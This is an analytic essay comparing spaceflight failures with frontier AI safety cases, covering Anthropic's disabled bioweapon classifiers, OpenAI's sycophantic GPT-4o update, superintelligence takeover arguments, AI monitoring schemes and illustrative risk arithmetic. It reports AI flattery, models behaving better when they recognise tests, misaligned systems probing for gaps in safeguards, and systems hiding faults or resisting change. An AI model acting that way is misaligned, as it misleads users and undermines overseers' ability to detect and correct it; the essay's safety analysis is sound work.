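A problem with biological safeguards did overturn an earlier rating. Anthropic runs classifiers that block requests for help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these classifiers did not run on traffic from outside contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people, vetted only by the firms that employed them, could use the models without the classifiers. The setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off the record of what they would have flagged, so one mistake disabled both the safeguard and the means of noticing that it was off.

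Anthropic later searched the surviving transcripts with another model. The search flagged 62 transcripts, excluding deliberate safety tests, and the company found no worrying misuse in them. It also argued that meaningful help with a weapon would take weeks of repeated contact. These are good reasons to think little harm resulted. Still, the company retroactively made its rating for known biological and chemical weapons less favourable, because the rating had assumed a protection that was partly missing. In NASA's terms this was an underappreciated risk, and a test request sent through a contractor's account could have exposed it.

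### OpenAI's flattering model

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. This clearly contradicted the Model Spec of the time, in which OpenAI told its models not to be sycophantic.

OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had done well in the company's standard tests and in trials with users. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. No test measured flattery directly. A new training signal based on users' approval had probably weakened the one that limited flattery. The company promised to add tests for flattery and to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release.

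OpenAI had a requirement against flattery, but nobody had turned it into a test. The Mars Polar Lander project similarly failed to test its software against false touchdown signals. Informal doubts among OpenAI's testers also had little effect, much like those of the Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators. The flattery became obvious once millions of people used the model, and OpenAI could restore the old version. But a developer may not notice misbehaviour that a model hides, and restoring an old version can't undo irreversible harm.

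### How much confidence the arguments can support

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined how to assign a level of confidence to such arguments. They worked through a sample argument that a model was not capable enough to help much with cyberattacks. They found it hard to justify numerical confidence levels, but trying to do so improved the argument by making people look for ways each step could fail. To make the estimates easier to repeat, they had several AI models judge each basic claim, compare reasons and revise their answers. Models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts.

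Even rough numbers would help with a report like Anthropic's. Suppose a reader is 95% sure of each of its eight main claims. If the doubts were independent, the chance that all eight hold would be 0.95^8, or about 66%. But the doubts are correlated, because several claims depend on the models' lack of covert capabilities. That makes it more likely that all eight hold, but it also means that several could fail together. If a claim failed, the argument would no longer support the rating and the reader would have to rely on a prior, but this would not mean that a catastrophe was likely.

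## How far the spaceflight record transfers to AI

If a developer's safety argument fails, the reader has to rely on a prior. Spaceflight can provide one because engineers have published so much about what went wrong. Its usefulness depends on how closely an AI system resembles a spacecraft and on which part of the record the reader uses.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Specification | What people checked | Where the failure lay | Real use | Claim and outcome |
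|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle primary software | Detailed | The whole program, with a separate test team | Mostly off-nominal cases | 135 flights | 1 in 4,400 per launch; no losses, but too few flights to confirm it |
| Shuttle as a whole | Detailed for parts, weaker on how they interact | Parts and listed accident scenarios | Booster seals and tank foam | 24 flights before the first loss | Managers claimed 1 in 100,000; in hindsight, about 1 in 12 at first |
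| Ariane 5 | Detailed, but without the new trajectory | The code and separate units | An assumption carried over from Ariane 4 | None on the new rocket | Engineers relied on a physical limit or a large margin; lost on its first flight |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | Correct about units | The flight software, but hardly the ground program | A ground program that broke its specification | Months of cruise | Staff thought reaching Mars orbit was routine; lost on arrival |
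| Mars Polar Lander | Omitted the false touchdown signals | Most of the usual steps, with one crucial test wired wrongly | Probably the software requirements | No landings | A team of over 50 experts had no remaining concerns; lost |
| Remote Agent | Rules and models written by people | A simplified version of one part | Code written after that check | About a day in flight | No formal claim; one program stuck, spacecraft unharmed |
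| Waymo's cars | No complete one | Driving results and simulations | Closed lanes and other unusual situations | 271 million miles | 82% fewer injury crashes on ordinary streets; freeway service stopped |
| Frontier AI models | Broad values | Tests, audits and samples of activity | So far, mainly test set-ups and missing safeguards | Heavy, but only months per model | Ratings in words; Anthropic made one less favourable in retrospect |

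Several of these failures occurred just outside what people had checked. Ariane's supplier never tested its software on the real trajectory, and the group that checked Remote Agent never examined the code that deadlocked. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. Anthropic's bioweapon filters were missing from contractors' accounts. A developer's list of completed checks is therefore less useful than a list of what those checks did not cover.

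Only the Shuttle and Waymo's cars have been in use long enough to yield meaningful statistics, and only the Shuttle as a whole came with numerical risk claims that experience later contradicted. The best evidence of how much an estimate can understate risk therefore comes from one vehicle with two accidents, with some support from a few rockets and the 1975 reactor study.

The Shuttle's software is a rather poor comparison for a frontier model, because it had exact requirements, did one job and usually changed by a few percent a year. Waymo's cars are a better guide to a model's everyday mistakes, because they also lack a full specification and fail often enough for a failure rate to be measured. For rare catastrophes, the closest case is the Shuttle as a whole. Its analysts listed the accidents they could think of, the organisation behind the risk estimates wanted to fly, and there were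 too few flights to correct a bad estimate quickly.

### Why a trained model has no defect density

An inspector who counts defects per thousand lines has to identify each faulty line and explain what it should have done. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, notes that engineers can read traditional software line by line, but nobody can look at 500 billion numbers and understand the behaviour they produce. A single model weight is neither right nor wrong, because it affects many behaviours and each behaviour depends on many weights. Retraining that removes one fault may create or hide others, so engineers can't keep a running total of faults.

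The nearest substitute is a failure rate, but this depends on the requests as well as the model. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 1 in 10,000 ordinary requests and to 1 in 20 requests from people trying to trick it. If 1% of requests are attempts to trick it, the overall failure rate is about 1 in 1,700. If 10% are, the same model has a failure rate of about 1 in 200.

Defect density still applies to the ordinary code around a model, such as filters, permission checks and test environments. At Dvorak's rates, 100,000 lines of this code would contain 10 to 100 residual defects, at most about one of them potentially catastrophic. The lessons of flight software apply most directly to this surrounding layer, where several of Anthropic's failures in 2026 began with wrong settings or faulty set-ups.

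### Superintelligence and space probes

The best-known comparison with spaceflight concerns superintelligence, a kind of AI that does not exist yet and would exceed every human at almost every mental task. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that building one with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

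The chapter "A Cursed Problem", as Kraus summarises it, compares aligning an AI system with engineering space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. Defects in a space probe often appear only after launch. A nuclear reaction can accelerate faster than the reactor's operators can respond. Computer security has to withstand an intelligent opponent who looks for unusual cases, and in alignment that opponent could be the AI itself.

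Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, adds two lost spacecraft, Viking 1 and Mars Observer. NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when engineers sent it new battery software in November 1982. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive corrections. NASA lost contact with Mars Observer on 21 August 1993, a few days before it was due to enter orbit, according to Nautilus' *This Mars Probe Went Missing* (2025). The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted.

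NASA understood the relevant physics and chemistry extremely well, but no test on Earth reproduced 11 months in space. Yudkowsky argues that AI developers are in a much worse position because they understand their models far less well than NASA understood its spacecraft. He accepts that developers can learn from weaker systems, but argues that those lessons have to hold the first time a system is powerful enough to kill everyone. Nobody can rehearse that safely, and good behavior in a weaker system is poor evidence that a much more powerful one can be trusted.

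### The critics' replies

Some critics answer that machine learning is much more forgiving than rocketry. A model usually still works after engineers double its size or its training data, whereas a rocket with fuel tanks twice the size might explode. They add that engineers can replace parts of an AI system without breaking the rest. Defenders of the comparison reply that this evidence concerns making a model capable, which is a separate problem from giving it the right aims, just as a rocket can fly very well and still miss the Moon because of a small navigation error.

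OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o is evidence both for and against applying the spaceflight record to AI. It did well on the standard tests even though its behaviour had become worse. But OpenAI restored the old version within days, which no rocket team can do after a launch. Critics are right that developers can correct AI in use, as long as the failure is visible and the harm is limited.

Another reply, from the discussion of *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, is that the conditions in which mistakes are survivable may not differ from the dangerous ones in any way that matters, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The answer there is that gradual progress from one set of conditions to the other "does not change the need to generalize across them".

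Delta rockets did well with a design inherited from Thor, but the first Ariane 5 was lost because of code inherited from Ariane 4. The Ariane engineers could have checked that code against the new trajectory because they knew which physical quantities would change. AI developers have no comparable list of what changes from one model to the next.

Kraus also questions whether there will be a clear dividing line between AI that is weak enough to study safely and AI that is too powerful to stop. If AI improves gradually, developers could keep using each generation to make the next one safer. Historical comparisons can also support optimism, since today's most capable AI developed from fairly harmless chat assistants, whereas nuclear weapons developed from lethal explosives.

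Kraus finds parts of the book's fictional scenario implausible, including a company's release of an extremely capable system with no real safety testing. That doubt looks justified, since by 2026 Anthropic was publishing long risk reports and allowing outside reviews. But Anthropic had also taken about three months to notice that models in its hacking exercises could reach the real internet.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, one critic agrees that every increase in ability carries some chance of an irreversible catastrophe. But the critic expects work with weaker systems to reduce that chance substantially, depending on how much time people have and how similar the systems are. On this view, the two sides disagree about how much of that work will carry over. Two lost spacecraft can't settle that, particularly as one probably had a hardware failure and the other had already worked for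 six years.

### What high-reliability engineering requires

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, argued on Twitter in 2021 and 2022 that AI safety researchers were wrong to reject the methods of other engineering fields. He wanted hundreds of pages of specifications, with acceptable error rates for each use. The essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* is partly a reply to him. In the essay, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that could, for example, found and run an innovative company by itself.

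The essay's author used to work at an engineering firm where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. Their method required them to:

- know exactly what the device should do in every situation that mattered;
- know the conditions it would face, such as heat, vibration and attack;
- understand it well enough to calculate its performance from the properties of its parts;
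- compare those calculations with many detailed measurements, since a bare pass or fail can hide a gap in understanding.

Although nobody could test the solar sensor inside the Sun's atmosphere, it worked the first time because its engineers understood it well enough to predict how it would behave there. It is a useful counterexample to the famous losses because it shows that careful engineers can succeed without a full test beforehand.

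An AI that runs a company fails the first requirement on the list, a specification, because it would be valuable for doing work that nobody could lay out for it day by day. In 1994 Jeff Bezos could not have specified Amazon's later cloud-computing business. Developers could instead write down only what the AI must not do, but the essay argues that an AI that follows the letter of the rules will find loopholes, and that if it reliably follows their spirit, "don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages of rules.

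The second half of this argument goes too far. A detailed rule can settle cases where well-meaning people disagree, and it gives testers something to check. One reader of the essay points out that developers already write long specifications for current models and keep extending them. But the argument is right that making a specification longer does not by itself make a model follow it.

The essay still concludes that AGI will need this kind of engineering, because some situations will not allow a second attempt. Its author does not know how to supply the missing understanding, and suspects that the specification would have to describe a system's motives instead of its actions.

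### The case for ordinary safety engineering

Safety engineers object that complex systems already work despite unreliable parts. Computers often supervise other computers. For example, a small circuit restarts a frozen phone, and a simple program checks a complicated program's plan. The supervisor can be more reliable than the system it monitors because its task is much simpler. Some readers of the essay suggest applying this approach to AI, for example by making a model resist a particular kind of attack 99.99% of the time, or by having many mostly reliable AIs check one another.

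High reliability in one setting does not guarantee it elsewhere. A car that is 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track may fail in cold rain, and determined users still find ways around models' safeguards. AIs that check one another may share the same failures, especially if they are copies of one model. Most backups protect against accidents, but a misaligned AI's failures would not be random, because it might look for the one case that every safeguard misses.

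Another reader recommends a method Leveson developed. Engineers specify the outcomes they can't accept and the situations that make those outcomes possible, without describing everything the system should do. For instance, if lightning would destroy a device, they treat being outdoors in a thunderstorm as a dangerous state and design the system to avoid it.

Forbidding dangerous states seems promising for today's models. An unmonitored AI agent with access to very sensitive computers is in a dangerous state, whatever its intentions. Engineers can test a rule against that state as they would any ordinary requirement, without understanding the model's weights. The rule would have covered the unlogged agent at Anthropic whose helpers deleted many jobs. This approach doesn't protect against dangerous states that nobody has thought of.

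Ordinary safety engineering can also lead to the conclusion that AI should not be used. In a report for the Institute for Security and Technology (2020), Leveson presents the careful requirements analysis behind the Shuttle's software as a model for systems that control nuclear weapons. Leveson thinks the same standards rule out "unassurable technologies like AI" in those systems. Developers who appeal to established engineering practice should accept that it sometimes rules out a use.

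### What the Challenger comparison adds

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) uses the Shuttle to discuss the burden of proof. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can ignore it. Before Challenger's last flight, engineers at the booster manufacturer warned that cold could cause the seals to fail. NASA officials objected to delaying the launch, and the company's managers overruled the engineers.

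Price admits that the AI case is less clear. The booster engineers had designed the part they worried about, while AI experts disagree about systems that nobody has built. NASA also had people whose job was to assess the warning, whereas AI had no comparable institutions in 2023. Organisations such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute now do some of that work, though METR still depends on developers for access.

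For a disaster that could kill everyone, Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a minimum standard, and calls it a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. It is also unclear what would count as one flight for an AI system. The comparison therefore supports demanding strong evidence more than it supports any particular probability of disaster.

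### Why the record may be too pessimistic

People remember disasters better than repairs, so a reader who knows only Ariane 5 and the two Mars losses will think flight software fails more often than it does. Discover magazine describes space missions that ran into trouble after launch and still succeeded, sometimes very narrowly, including Mariner 10's flight to Mercury. This bias is a strong objection to a prior taken from a list of accidents, but a weaker one to NASA's margins, which come from whole programmes, including their successful flights. However, Benjamin and colleagues had only a few programmes to work with.

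The margins may also transfer poorly to AI because they mostly describe how badly people judged hardware. Software is known to have contributed to only about 2% of launch failures between 1957 and 1999, and seals, valves and engines matter much more in a rocket than in a language model. The margins may still be informative about overconfidence and missing scenarios, which are not limited to hardware. Nobody has measured the equivalent ratio for software alone, so the focus on hardware makes the margins less certain but doesn't show that they are too high.

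Developers can also change software after release, as engineers did to correct Starliner's second error while the capsule was in space. But an update caused the loss of Viking 1, and Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again after two updates. Corrections help most when people notice the fault in time and the fix does no harm, so they would help least with a system that hides its faults or resists being changed.

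### Why it may be too optimistic

Engineers could compare flight software with its requirements. Ariane 5's requirements had a gap, but investigators could say exactly what was missing once they looked at the trajectory. With a general-purpose model, people may disagree about whether an answer is a failure at all. The model's uses also change constantly, because customers connect it to new tools and give it tasks its developers never considered. A rocket's payload and trajectory change too, but engineers usually know about the changes before launch.

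Deception has no close equivalent in spaceflight. An AI model that recognises a test might behave better during it, which a booster seal cannot do. NASA's margins reflect honest mistakes about passive hardware, so they do not account for deception.

Repeated trials are scarce in both fields. Communications satellites often share a design, but nearly every deep-space probe is a custom build (Hackaday, 2017). Millions of uses of an AI model provide little information about a rare danger that only appears in unusual conditions, because they all involve the same weights and most are routine.

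NASA's guidance allows the margin to fall to zero after at least 125 uses if there are signs that the risk has levelled off. If each conversation counted as a use, a popular chatbot would reach 125 almost immediately, but few conversations expose it to anything like the stress of a rocket launch. If each new model counted as a use, a company that released six a year would need about 21 years to reach 125.

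These problems matter most for catastrophes. Developers can correct AI systems more often than spacecraft, so a prior based on lost missions would probably be too pessimistic for common, visible failures. Frequent correction helps much less with rare or hidden failures, so low estimates of their probability may be more wrong than the spaceflight record suggests.

### An illustrative prior for one claim

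Suppose a developer claims that its models have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any one year. This claim and the probabilities below are invented, and only the margins come from NASA.

A margin of 4 would raise the total risk to 1 in 200, and a margin of 9 would raise it to 1 in 100. A reviewer could defend either margin, because competition between AI companies creates at least significant time pressure and the technology is new. However, NASA's analysts derived these margins for the risk of losing a vehicle in one use, so applying them to a yearly risk from AI is a large extrapolation.

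The formula of Ord and colleagues gives another estimate. If the argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the yearly risk is 5% when it is, the total is:

0.001 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0059, or about 1 in 170

Ord and colleagues recommend estimating the chance that an argument is flawed by considering its theory, model and calculations separately. For an AI safety claim, the theory might be that a misaligned system would leave evidence, the model might be the list of ways it could cause harm, and the calculations would include the test scores. If the theory has a 97% chance of being good enough, the model a 95% chance given that the theory is, and the calculations a 98% chance given that both are, then the chance that all three are good enough is about 90%.

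That would make the chance of a flaw about 10%, but a wide range of figures is defensible. Ord and colleagues cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which roughly 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Audits have found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets. Many such errors would not overturn a conclusion, so these figures are not direct estimates of how often a safety argument fails.

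The table shows the total yearly risk for other inputs, with the developer's claim unchanged.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | 1% yearly risk if flawed | 5% yearly risk if flawed | 20% yearly risk if flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 920 | 1 in 670 | 1 in 330 |
| 10% | 1 in 530 | 1 in 170 | 1 in 48 |
| 30% | 1 in 270 | 1 in 64 | 1 in 16 |

The results differ by a factor of more than 50. The middle result is close to those from NASA's margins, but this agreement comes from the choice of inputs and does not confirm either method.

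The two methods give very different answers when the claimed risk is lower. If the developer claims a risk of 1 in a million, a margin of 4 raises it only to 1 in 200,000. The formula still gives about 1 in 200, because nearly all the risk comes from the chance of a flaw. For the Shuttle managers' claim of 1 in 100,000 per flight, the margin would have given 1 in 20,000 and the formula, with the same inputs, 1 in 200. In hindsight, the risk on the first flight was about 1 in 12, so both methods would have underestimated it, the margin by much more. A multiplier designed for careful assessments should not be used to justify a very low estimate that has little evidence behind it.

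### Why applying both corrections counts the same doubt twice

Applying both NASA's margin and the formula would be a mistake. Raising the claim to 1 in 200 with the margin and then putting that figure into the formula gives about 1 in 105. Multiplying the formula's result by five is worse and gives 1 in 34.

Both calculations count much of the same doubt twice. Before the Columbia accident, for example, the danger from foam was both an underappreciated risk, which the margin is meant to cover, and a flaw in any argument that the Shuttle was safe, which the formula is meant to cover. If a flawed argument means a 5% yearly risk, an 8% chance of a flaw has the same effect as a margin of 4, and an 18% chance has the same effect as a margin of 9.

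A reviewer can use both the margin and the formula if they cover different things. The margin might allow for dangers missing from the developer's list, and the formula only for other mistakes, such as corrupted test data. If those other mistakes have a 1% chance and carry the same 5% yearly risk, the total is about 1 in 180. Doubt about the margin's size does not justify a second correction either. If margins of 4 and 9 seem equally likely, the reviewer can average the two resulting risks, which gives about 1 in 130.

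### Evidence that would narrow the range

The most useful evidence would be a record of how earlier claims turned out. Suppose someone checked 20 AI safety arguments and found serious flaws in two. The 95% range for the flaw rate would be about 1% to 32%. If a flawed argument meant a 5% yearly risk, the total yearly risk would be between about 1 in 620 and 1 in 60. Finding ten flawed arguments out of 100 would narrow that range to between 1 in 290 and 1 in 100. Such checks would require developers to publish claims specific enough to be proved wrong.

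Outside review also helps, and it helps more the more often reviewers catch mistakes. If a safety argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, and reviewers catch 60% of flawed arguments and never reject a sound one, passing their review would lower the total risk from 1 in 170 to about 1 in 320. If they catch only 10% of flawed arguments, the risk would fall to 1 in 180. Researchers could measure how often reviewers catch flaws by planting errors in sample safety arguments, as they have already planted hidden goals in models.

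Developers can offer a second argument that supports the same limit for different reasons. If each argument has a 10% chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, both are flawed 1% of the time and the total risk is about 1 in 670. If the second argument is flawed in half the cases where the first is, the total risk is 1 in 290. An argument that a model has no harmful aims and an argument that it could not act on them could both depend on the same tests for hidden abilities, so they may be less independent than they look.

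Waiting is much less effective. Ten years without a catastrophe would lower the chance of a flaw only from 10% to about 6%, and the total risk to 1 in 245. Lowering the chance of a flaw to 1% would take about 48 years without a catastrophe, even if the models and their uses stayed the same.

Developers can also reduce the harm if their argument is wrong. Limiting a model's access to sensitive systems might lower the yearly risk in that case from 5% to 1%, which would bring the total from 1 in 170 to 1 in 530. Engineers can test many such limits as ordinary software. But the total would still far exceed the risk allowed by Price's aviation standard, if that standard were applied to each year. If the yearly risk under a flawed argument stayed at 5%, the chance of a flaw would have to be below 2 in a million to meet the standard.
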